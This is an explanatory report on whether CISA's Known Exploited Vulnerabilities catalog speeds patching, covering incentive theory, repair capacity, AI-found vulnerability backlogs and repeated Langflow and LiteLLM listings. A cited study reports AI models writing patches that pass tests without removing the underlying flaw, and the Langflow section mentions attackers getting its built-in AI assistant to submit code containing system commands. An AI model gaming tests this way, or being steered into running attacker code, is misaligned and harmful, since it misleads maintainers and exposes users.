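Severity explains part of the gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws that Bitsight tracked were rated critical under CVSS, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations tend to fix severe flaws first. When Edwards compared flaws of the same severity, organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium flaws there was almost no difference, which suggests that a KEV entry alone isn't enough to make organisations hurry. Administrators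 may act on an entry only when the CVSS score is also high, or the entry may matter less than the other things that make a severe, exploited flaw alarming.

*A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, an earlier Bitsight study by Al Rashid, tracked 140 flaws at about 101,000 organisations. For most of the flaws, about 5% of the organisations still affected made the repair each month, but 33 flaws were repaired much faster. CISA had issued an alert or advisory about 38 of the 140, and 55% of those were among the 33, compared with 12% of the rest. Flaws discussed on Twitter were also more likely to be repaired fast (38%, compared with 14% of the others). Neither comparison shows what caused the faster repair, because a flaw that frightens administrators is likely to attract a CISA alert, a lot of tweets and a quick patch.

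Every listed flaw also has a remedy, while some unlisted ones may have none. Listed flaws tend to be in more widely used products. The typical listed flaw affected about 1 in 1,000 organisations, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the typical unlisted flaw. Edwards found that organisations were somewhat more likely to fix widespread flaws on time.

Any study that sorts flaws by whether they are in the catalog now, and measures repair time from detection, can also credit the catalog with repairs made before the flaw was listed. According to Qualys, organisations had already fixed 12% of the instances in the latest year's data before CISA listed the flaw, and 17% in the previous year's. The listing cannot have caused these repairs, except perhaps where someone expected it.

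Some biases make listing look less effective than it is. CISA lists some flaws years after their discovery, when most of the machines that still have them are neglected. In Bitsight's data, for example, organisations fixed Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, by CISA's deadline in only 0.44% of cases. That low rate reflects the state of the remaining machines more than the influence of the catalog. Even so, most of these differences favour listed flaws, so the ratio of 3.5 probably overstates the effect of listing.

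### A better test

A stronger study would compare how fast organisations fixed a flaw before and after its listing. A researcher would match each listed flaw with an unlisted one of similar age, severity and publicity, in a similar product and with a patch available. For each flaw, the researcher would then count how many of the still-affected organisations fixed it each week.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of affected organisations fixed each flaw per week before the listing. Afterwards, the rate rises to 12% for the listed flaw and 6% for its match. The listed flaw's rate would probably have risen by 2 points anyway, as its match's did, so the estimated effect of listing is the other 6 points. But if organisations were already fixing the listed flaw at 11% a week before CISA acted, the listing explains little of the final gap, however large it is.

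The effect of a listing is hardest to separate from the effect of news about the attacks. The listing and the news often come out within the same few days, so an administrator who installs a patch that week may be responding to either. To separate the two effects, a researcher could study flaws whose exploitation became public well before CISA listed them. The researcher could also compare listed flaws with exploited flaws that had patches but that CISA left out because they had little federal relevance.

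Poor records make it difficult to tell whether listed flaws get fixed sooner. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, built timelines of flaws from public databases for Luxembourg's CIRCL. Most of the exploitation dates they found were the dates when a catalog listed the flaw, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalog added or imported a backlog. A study that used these dates could not separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the listing. In the researchers' first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates came from a collection tool that recorded the publication of attack code as an attack.

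No published study appears to have made this matched comparison for the KEV catalog. Qualys has some of the necessary data, since it knows when it detected each instance and when CISA listed the flaw. But its published curves start on the day of listing and put all earlier repairs at day 0, so they can't show whether repair sped up after listing. The best evidence of an effect so far is that agencies, which have a legal duty to fix listed flaws, meet deadlines more often than other organisations. The evidence that a list changes behaviour without such a duty is much weaker.

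### Do developers release patches sooner?

These figures measure how soon organisations install patches. The research on how soon developers write patches is older, and most of it is about the public disclosure of flaws rather than their addition to an official list.

In the classic study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that disclosure made developers 137% more likely to release a patch. They used records from Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Developers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source developers were faster than companies that keep their code private.

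The result depends on how one analyses the data. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released to plot how long flaws went without a patch. The plot did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches, but it did not account for differences between published flaws and privately reported ones. Arora and colleagues estimated the influence of severity and type of developer as well as disclosure. Their estimate is therefore more informative than the plot, but it relies on the model having captured the differences that matter. Studies of the KEV catalog face the same difficulty.

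Kenna Security (2020), working with the Cyentia Institute, studied 473 exploited flaws and found that publishing attack code before a patch existed did not make companies treat the repair as urgent. This does not directly contradict the earlier study, because announcing a flaw is different from publishing a working attack, and the software industry had changed a great deal since 2003. Compulsory disclosure may also lead to more attacks if most users ignore the updates, as *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) points out.

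Direct contact from a security body may matter as much as publicity. Arora and colleagues found that developers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, and suggest that its close links with developers and its analysis of each flaw might explain this. CERT/CC may also have handled the more important flaws, which developers would have fixed sooner anyway. CISA also contacts manufacturers directly, urging them to finish a patch so that it can list the flaw. According to Goldstein and colleagues, this process can take days, depending on how quickly the manufacturer replies and how far along the patch is. They do not report how often the request works or how much time it saves.

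A patch sometimes comes after a listing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws where the first evidence of a patch came after the first evidence of exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Most of these gaps ran from a catalog's listing to a fix from a distributor, an organisation that packages other developers' software for its own users. This suggests that a listing could put pressure on distributors, but without a comparison to unlisted flaws, we can't tell whether it made them act sooner.

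The rule that a listed flaw must have a remedy can make delay convenient for the original developer. If there is no workaround, delaying the patch also delays the KEV entry and the customer questions that follow. CISA can still warn the public in other ways, but these warnings do not start the deadlines that come with a listing.

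## Why could a deadline on listed flaws draw work away from larger risks?

A developer who must repair a listed flaw by Friday may have to put off other work. The delay leaves users worse off only if the other work would have prevented more harm than the repair. Economists have a theory of when a reward or penalty for one task damages the rest of a job, and it applies fairly directly to repair deadlines.

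### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Older economic models could not settle the dispute because they assumed a worker with only one task, so a bonus could only change how hard the worker tried. In a job with several tasks, a bonus also changes how the worker divides effort among them.

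A version of the model with two tasks shows why. Suppose a teacher spends *e*₁ hours on test material and *e*₂ hours on everything else. On top of a fixed salary, the school pays a rate *p*₁ for progress on the tests and *p*₂ for progress on the rest. The work costs the teacher an amount *C* that depends only on the total hours. The teacher therefore chooses the hours that maximise

*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ − *C*(*e*₁ + *e*₂).

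An hour on either task is equally tiring, so the teacher spends every hour on the task with the higher rate. The teacher splits time between the two tasks only if the rates are equal.

The school could try to reward curiosity too, but it has no good way to measure it. If the measure is noisy, part of the teacher's pay depends on chance, and a teacher who dislikes risk will want compensation. In the model, this compensation is ½*rp*₂²σ², where *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk, *p*₂ is the bonus rate for curiosity, and σ² is the variance of the measure. The noisier the measure, the lower the best rate for curiosity. The rate for test scores must then be low too, or the teacher will abandon curiosity altogether. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, even though the school can measure test scores perfectly well. This relies on teachers doing useful work without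 a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer can reduce the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A software company could have a separate team for listed flaws, but it would then have fewer people for everything else.

A penalty for missing a deadline works like a bonus for meeting it. Anyone with access to the system can check whether a company fixed a listed flaw by the due date. The harm prevented by fixing an unlisted flaw is much harder to measure, because the attacks never happened. The theory therefore predicts that deadlines will pull effort towards listed flaws. This may not be bad for users, because fixing listed flaws may be the more valuable task and developers, unlike the teachers in the model, may have been neglecting it.

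### When users lose and when they gain

Suppose a developer has ten working days and a choice of two fixes, each of which takes all ten. Fix A repairs a listed flaw and prevents 40 units of harm, while Fix B repairs an unlisted flaw and prevents 100. Suppose also that the developer cares about all of this harm, perhaps because customers who suffer it will leave. Without a deadline, the developer chooses B.

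With a penalty of 80 for missing the deadline on A, fixing B is worth 100 − 80 = 20 to the developer and fixing A is worth 40, so the developer now chooses A. Users get 40 units of protection instead of the 100 they would have had from B, a displacement of 60.

With a penalty of 50, fixing B would still be worth 50, so the developer would fix B and accept the penalty. Any penalty below 60 would leave that choice unchanged. Having twenty days would also solve the problem, since the developer could make both fixes and users would lose nothing.

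That last result assumes that neither flaw does any harm before it is fixed. If attackers are already using both, the order matters even when there is time for both fixes. Suppose the flaw that B repairs does 5 units of harm to users a day and the one that A repairs does 2. Doing A first leaves the worse flaw open for an extra ten days, which adds 50 units of harm, compared with 20 if B is done first.

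The same kind of penalty can also help users. Suppose now that fix A prevents 100 units of harm, but the developer counts only 20 of them because most of the victims are not its customers. Fix B prevents 40 units, and the developer counts them all because they would fall on paying customers. Without the penalty, the developer chooses B. A penalty of 30 for missing A cuts the value of B to 10, so the developer chooses A, which spares users 60 more units of harm than B would.

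In general, if the developer values fixes A and B at *a* and *b*, a penalty *P* for skipping A makes it choose A when *P* is greater than *b* − *a*. The effect on users is the difference between the harm that A and B actually prevent, which doesn't depend on *P*. A heavier penalty therefore makes the switch to A more likely whether or not it reduces harm to users.

Real penalties vary widely. For federal agencies under the 2021 directive, *P* was mostly embarrassment. A cloud company can lose its FedRAMP certification and, with it, its federal customers. The size of that loss depends on the company's federal sales and has little to do with how dangerous the flaw is. For a company with large federal contracts, it could outweigh the benefit of almost any unlisted fix. FedRAMP reduces the conflict by accepting some measures that block access to a flaw. If such a measure takes one day and the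 full repair takes ten, the developer can meet the deadline and start on B nine days sooner.

A deadline therefore does damage only if the developer is short of time and the list is a worse guide to harm than the developer's existing incentives. There is some evidence on both points.

### How much spare capacity is there?

In 2022 organisations seemed to have plenty of capacity to fix flaws outside the KEV list. The Cyentia Institute, working with Cisco, found that the typical organisation could repair about 15% of its open flaws each month, while keeping up with new KEV entries required about 1.5%, leaving about nine tenths of its capacity for other flaws.

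Slower organisations had less capacity left for other flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites similar data in which the median company repaired 15.5% of its open flaws a month, but a quarter of companies repaired less than 6.6%. If the list also required those slower companies to repair 1.5% of their open flaws a month, it would have taken up at least 23% of their capacity.

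Counting flaws may also understate the work of fixing them. One routine Windows update can close dozens of flaws on a laptop, while fixing a single flaw in a router may require a planned outage at night. If listed flaws are harder to fix than average, they take more than a tenth of the effort.

Monthly figures also don't show the effect of short deadlines. An organisation that repairs 15% of its flaws a month repairs about 0.5% a day. If a whole month's listed flaws came due in the same three days, they would take up all of its repair capacity for those days, even though it had plenty to spare over the month. CISA often sets shorter deadlines now than it did in 2022, so listed flaws are more likely to crowd out other repairs today.

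Even so, most organisations do not seem to have put the list ahead of all their other work. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox*, which uses the same 2022 data, reports that 96.2% of organisations had at least one listed flaw open. New flaws are added all the time, so even a careful organisation would often have one open, but organisations that put the list first would probably have had fewer open flaws from it. Most organisations in the data had no legal duty to follow the list, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how organisations would respond to a binding deadline.

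The number of flaws has grown quickly since 2022. Shaffer and Voicu's *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) reports just over 48,000 CVE identifiers for 2025 and cites a mid-year forecast of 65,632 for 2026 from FIRST, an association of security response teams. The 2026 count had already reached 93,450 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). AI tools that search code for flaws are a major reason for the growth.

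### The backlog of flaws found by AI

These capacity figures all describe people who install patches. The best recent evidence about people who write patches comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Claude models. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and tracks the results in a public ledger.

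VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of 2 November. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes since early September and called the result a "staggering failure".

The figure of 217 undercounts repairs because it includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's own dashboard, which listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix. Repairs also continued, despite the impression that they had almost stopped. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers had patched about 200 more in two months.

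The backlog is large even on the better figures. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list. By November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. The share patched had doubled to 12%, but the number unpatched had tripled to almost 4,500. At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if no new flaws were reported.

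They will not need to patch them all, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also tends to overrate the danger. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

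VulnCheck traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic and knew of exploitation in only two cases, so a maintainer is probably right to put a listed flaw ahead of a typical report from Glasswing. That number could rise, though, because the project is only seven months old and Anthropic keeps the details of many flaws secret while maintainers work on them.

False alarms also take up time, because somebody has to read each report before dismissing it, and that person is often the one who would write the patches. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports. Anthropic has the same shortage of people. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually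 reviewed only about 6,000.

AI could also speed up repairs. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are large companies with staff who can check an AI model's work.

Without such staff the results may be worse. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws, varying the instructions and the accuracy of the information they gave the models. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without otherwise changing how the program behaved, and few met that standard. The models often left some routes open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause.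 The researchers chose difficult cases, and both companies have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

A large software company can probably meet a deadline on a listed flaw without delaying much else, but a small open-source project with hundreds of unread reports has no spare time, so any urgent fix delays other work. CISA's deadlines don't bind such a project, but its larger users do have deadlines and may press it for a patch.

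### Do official rules track harm better than existing incentives?

No published study seems to have compared what developers fixed because of the KEV catalog with what they would have fixed without it. Researchers have studied older security rules, which are broader than a list of flaws but create the same temptation to satisfy the rule and neglect whatever it doesn't cover.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied whether security spending works better when it is voluntary. They used data on 2,386 US healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009 and distinguished spending before a security failure from spending in response to one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations suffer failures.

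Organisations that spent money before a failure had fewer failures afterwards, but the benefit was smaller when they were under outside pressure to spend. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, gives a possible reason: an organisation under a mandate tries to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats. The multitask theory predicts this pattern. However, the study did not randomly assign mandates, and organisations that spend voluntarily may simply be better run.

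Kwon and Johnson also found evidence that favours mandates. Security spending had larger benefits across a whole state than for the organisation that paid, which suggests that one hospital's spending also protects others. A hospital that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little, like the developer who counts only 20 of the 100 units of harm that a fix prevents. A well-aimed rule could improve its choices. The study also found no sign that mandates weakened what organisations learned from their own failures.

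Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that how much a hospital gains from its security spending depends on whether it adopts security practices in substance or mainly as a symbol. A deadline can also lead to symbolic adoption if a company applies a patch to satisfy an auditor without checking whether the patch worked.

Rules can also have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard exactly. Six researchers divided up three US standards, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and at least three of them read each standard line by line. They discarded any problem they could not all agree on and rated the rest by likelihood and severity.

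The researchers found 148 problems, and four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of them. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. The researchers had favoured the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so experts might confirm a smaller share of the other 99.

All four experts had seen auditors use such standards as checklists, although the authorities behind them often insist that they are not checklists. One organisation in the study had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. Stevens and colleagues also note that auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment-card standard in September 2013, two months before a huge data breach. This shows that a company can devote a lot of labour to a standard and still have serious gaps, though it doesn't prove that the organisations would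 have been safer without the rules.

The payment-card rules also set a pass mark based on CVSS. A business subject to the scanning requirement must have an approved company scan its internet-facing systems every three months. With some exceptions, the business fails if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS base score of 4.0 or more. It can fail because of a flaw that no attacker has ever used, and the pass mark gives it no reason to fix a flaw with a score of 9 before one with a score of 5.

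A list of exploited flaws would probably be an improvement for a business that works to this pass mark, since CVSS is a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that ranking flaws by EPSS can cut the effort of patching critical flaws to an eighth of that required by a comparable CVSS strategy. A list based on real attacks should also save some of that effort.

New rules often add to old ones instead of replacing them. A cloud company that handles card payments and sells to the government has to pass the card industry's security scans and meet CISA's deadlines. Each rule may be sensible by itself, but together they leave less time for work that no rule covers.

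Some organisations do that work anyway. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) found in *Above and Beyond* that providers of essential services add their own security measures to fill gaps they see in the mandatory rules. Compliance does not push out all other work, at least in organisations that have the resources for both.

### How the list guides analysts and researchers

A list can also influence repairs indirectly, by changing which flaws people know most about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public reference on all flaws with CVE identifiers. Its analysts previously aimed to add details such as a severity score and the affected products to every record, a process NIST calls enrichment. Security teams use these details to decide which flaws concern them.

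On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) gave up that aim. It now prioritizes flaws that are in the KEV catalog or that affect either software the federal government uses or certain critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Other flaws still get a record, but with the label "lowest priority" and no date for further analysis. NIST also moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". The backlog contained no KEV entries, because NIST had always put those first.

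The reason was a lack of capacity. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

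Given the shortage, it makes sense for NIST to start with exploited flaws, and its priorities extend well beyond the catalog. But two of its three priorities depend on federal interests, so they repeat any bias the catalog has towards products that agencies use. A flaw in software used mainly by small firms abroad may get neither a KEV entry nor a full record. Without a list of affected products, a scanner may fail to match the flaw to the machines that have it. Their owners would then be less likely to fix it, and perhaps less likely to notice an attack and report it to CISA.

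NIST admits that the criteria may miss some dangerous flaws and lets anyone request an analysis by email. Only some of the information is lost, because the organisations that assign CVE identifiers often supply a severity score themselves, and CISA still publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and control for every identifier.

Researchers also use the list to build tools that rank flaws. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool trained to predict which flaws would soon enter the KEV catalog. The researchers assembled 269,331 weekly snapshots of flaws, each containing only what the public knew at the time. A flaw counted as a correct answer if CISA listed it within the next 30 days. In tests on later data, the tool placed 80% of the soon-to-be-listed flaws in its top 20 for the week, more than three times the share that EPSS placed there.

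The test was easier than an analyst's real job, because a typical week in the data had about 510 candidate flaws, while a real analyst would face more than 200,000. For each flaw that CISA went on to list, the researchers included a sample of 50 that it did not. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EPSS, which predicts attacks, because the test scored predictions of CISA's decisions.

CISA's catalog can differ a lot from the set of flaws that attackers use. The median flaw in the researchers' data entered the catalog 639 days after publication. The researchers warn that the listing date does not mark the start of exploitation, and they call the catalog a "weak" proxy. If their sample includes a flaw that attackers use but CISA never lists, that flaw counts as a negative example. This would apply to the BlackLotus flaw, which CISA had left out because it had no simple remedy. A tool that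 learns from such examples will tend to rank similar flaws low, and a team that follows its rankings will apply CISA's conditions for listing without having chosen them.

EPSS uses the catalog more safely. In the 2023 version that Jacobs and colleagues describe, a KEV entry was one of 1,477 pieces of information about a flaw. The model was trained on attacks detected by sensors around the world, so a flaw without a KEV entry could still get a high score if other evidence pointed to an attack.

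Legal duties can affect a tool's design even when its makers think the result makes little sense. Shaffer and Voicu's model starts with the probability *P* that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. It adjusts *P* for an organisation's defences and converts it into a daily rate, −ln(1 − *P*)/30. It then ranks possible repairs by how much they would reduce the total rate. Users can set a minimum probability for listed flaws so that the ranking satisfies rules such as BOD 26-04.

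In an invented example, an unlisted flaw has a 30% chance of exploitation and a listed one has 2%. Their daily rates are about 0.012 and 0.0007, so the unlisted flaw is nearly 18 times as urgent. If the user sets a minimum of 50% for listed flaws, the listed flaw's rate rises to 0.023 and it moves to the top, although it is no more dangerous than before. Shaffer and Voicu describe combining a record of past attacks with a forecast in this way as "not statistically coherent". They included the option because organisations are often obliged to repair listed flaws. It is off by default, so a team without that duty can rank its repairs by risk alone.

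## When an AI product is listed, does its maker fix the cause?

A developer can repair a listed flaw without removing the weakness behind it. Agencies that install the repair meet their deadline, but attackers may find another way to reach the same weakness. This happened with Langflow, a free program for building AI agents. CISA listed one Langflow flaw in May 2025 and five more between March and August 2026. Four of the six let a stranger run code on the machine that hosts Langflow, and three of those four involve the same function.

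### What Langflow does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software. Langflow's users build agents by connecting boxes on a screen that represent components such as a model, a set of instructions and a company database. The finished arrangement is called a flow. Users can also write their own boxes in the programming language Python, so the product is meant to run code that users supply.

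IBM makes Langflow and publishes its source code. HackerNoon reports that Langflow has more than 146,000 stars, which are developers' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a security company's analysis of attacks on Langflow, the people who run it are usually developers rather than security staff, and they often start with an internal trial that later becomes reachable from the internet. Callahan's *Langflow Becomes First AI Agent Platform Added to CISA’s Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (2026) adds that flows tend to contain keys to paid AI services, cloud accounts and databases. A break-in can therefore also harm people who don't use Langflow.

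### Six entries in fifteen months

Accounts of the listings disagree. Callahan counts the July 2026 entry as Langflow's second, but it was the fourth. CrowdSec counted six entries in the catalog's version of 27 August 2026, which matches the dates in the flaws' public records and in news reports:

| Flaw | Listed | Weakness | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | A function that checks code ran it for anyone | 1.3.0 |
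| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Visitors to a public flow could substitute their own code | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Langflow trusted requests from any website | 1.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | Users could run other people's flows | 1.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | The code-checking function ran strangers' code | 1.9.0 (disputed) |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | Anyone could get an administrator's login and use the code-checking function | 1.10.1 |

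### A login in front of unsafe code

Langflow has a function that checks users' Python code. Before version 1.3.0, it ran the code as part of the check and accepted code from anyone who could reach the machine. CISA listed this flaw on 5 May 2025, according to its official CVE record, MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025). Langflow's developers fixed it "by adding authentication", according to a later advisory of theirs that GCVE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) reproduces. The function now required a login, but it still ran whatever code it received.

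A researcher then found another route to the same unsafe step and described it on HackerNoon. Owners can make a flow public so that visitors can use it without an account. A visitor could send Langflow a version of the flow containing new code, and Langflow would run that version instead of the stored one. It ran the code without a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the machine. The developers could not require a login, as they had in their first repair, because public flows are meant to work without one.

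According to both the developers' advisory and the researcher's account, the first patch blocked one way to reach the unsafe code execution but did not remove it. CISA listed the second flaw on 25 March 2026 and gave agencies until 8 April to address it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The security company Expel gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. CrowdSec dates that release to 14 April, six days after the deadline, although earlier test versions may have contained the fix.

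The login was also weak. In July 2026 IBM disclosed that a standard Langflow installation would issue an administrator's login to anyone who requested one over the network, which an attacker could use to reach the code-checking function from the first listing. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. If that range is right, the login added in 1.3.0 never kept strangers out of a standard installation. IBM released its patch on 17 July 2026, more than 14 months after the first listing.

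SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Tomcat Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM described the problem as "two distinct issues", the free login and the running of code. The July patch did not end the second issue. In August, *CVE-2026-17633* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described another flaw that let logged-in attackers run code of their choice. It affected versions up to 1.10.3, which was released after the July patch.

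### A year between report and listing

Outside researchers had warned Langflow's developers about the code-checking function long before July 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend that reports flaws to developers, told them about CVE-2026-0770 on 18 July 2025, ten weeks after the first listing. It asked about progress in September and October, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026). In January 2026 it disclosed the flaw publicly, with no patch available. The same day, it disclosed two more flaws with the same history of requests, one in the same function and one in the code for users' own components.

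The Zero Day Initiative said an attacker could use CVE-2026-0770 without logging in, even though the developers had changed the affected function to require a login. A likely explanation is that the software gives anyone an administrator's login.

CISA listed CVE-2026-0770 on 21 July 2026, a year after the first report, and gave agencies a deadline of 24 July. The entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026), refers agencies to version 1.9.0. But *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, states that no patch existed as of 27 July, and Expel gives the fixed version as 1.3.0. An agency that followed CISA's entry and upgraded to 1.9.0 could not have told from these sources whether the flaw was gone.

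### The two entries with a different cause

The other two listed flaws concern what Langflow trusts. One of them, CVE-2025-34291, affected versions up to 1.6.9, and CISA listed it on 21 May 2026, according to VPNCentral's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* (2026). If a logged-in user opened a malicious web page in another tab, the page could take over the user's account. Expel describes the remedy as accepting requests only from approved websites. This blocks that route into the account but does not limit what an intruder could do once inside, including running code.

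CVE-2026-55255 let any logged-in user run another user's flow because Langflow did not check who owned it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) confirms the listing on 7 July and gives 1.9.1 as the first safe version. The developers added the ownership check and changed an error message that could have revealed to an attacker which flows existed. This fixed the cause of that flaw but did not address the running of unsafe code.

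The unsafe code seems to have mattered more to at least one attacker. In June, researchers at the security company Sysdig watched an intruder use both CVE-2026-55255 and the older public-flow flaw. According to Callahan, the intruder worked persistently on the public-flow flaw but made only two requests using CVE-2026-55255, which had the higher CVSS score (9.9 against 9.3). CVE-2026-55255 was harder to use because the attacker needed a login and the identifier of someone else's flow.

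### Repairing one flaw or removing its cause

Fixing the cause in Langflow would mean making submitted code safe to run, for example by sandboxing it. That would take more work than adding a login, could break flows that need files or a network connection, and is not always the better choice for users.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that closing one entrance takes a day and building a sandbox takes 15. The developer's other work prevents 4 units of harm a day, so spending 14 more days on the sandbox allows 14 × 4 = 56 units of harm elsewhere. Each further entrance that attackers discover causes 30 units of harm before the developer closes it, and the day spent closing it allows another 4, for a total of 34. The developer should therefore close entrances as they are found if attackers will find only one more, but build the sandbox if they will find two, which would cause 68 units of harm.

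Attackers found several entrances to Langflow. A developer with a deadline of 3 or 14 days can still close the entrance first and then build the sandbox. But once the first repair is out, nothing in the KEV catalog gives the developer a reason to continue.

By August 2026 Langflow had some barriers around submitted code, including a setting that turns off users' own components. IBM's advisory of 24 August disclosed flaws that bypassed them, according to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026). One let a logged-in user get around the setting and run commands on the server. Another was that Langflow had not properly applied its limits on running code to a public entry point for agents.

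On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that two had CVSS scores of 9.8 and could be exploited without an account, and that only version 1.13.0 was safe. A third let an attacker with few privileges get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit code containing system commands. By then IBM was partly addressing the cause, but an incomplete security barrier still needs repeated fixes.

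Langflow's developers also strengthened an earlier fix for a flaw that CISA had not listed. CVE-2026-33497 let strangers read private files through the function that displays profile pictures. Version 1.7.1 blocked this by comparing file paths as text, a method that is easy to get slightly wrong. In March 2026 the developers replaced it with a more reliable check, which they released in April. CrowdSec did not see an attempt to exploit the flaw until August.

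### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models, also has several KEV entries, but there is less evidence that its fixes left a common cause in place. CISA listed CVE-2026-42208 in early May 2026, according to the automated tracker *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA added CVE-2026-59822 on 2 September and another LiteLLM flaw on 18 November.

CVE-2026-42208 let an attacker's text change a command that LiteLLM sent to its database. The developers fixed it in version 1.83.7, along with CVE-2026-42271, which let attackers insert another kind of command. Both flaws come from treating an outsider's text as an instruction. To prevent this in the database, Expel recommends keeping text and commands separate in every query. It would take a code review to tell whether LiteLLM's developers did this throughout the program or only in the query that attackers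 had used.

The September flaw was a different type. LiteLLM accepted a made-up access token, so a stranger could open a session and perhaps reach tools connected to the AI models. Version 1.84.0 fixed it, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The flaw does not appear to depend on anything the earlier repairs left behind, so repeated entries for a product do not by themselves show that its maker patches too narrowly.

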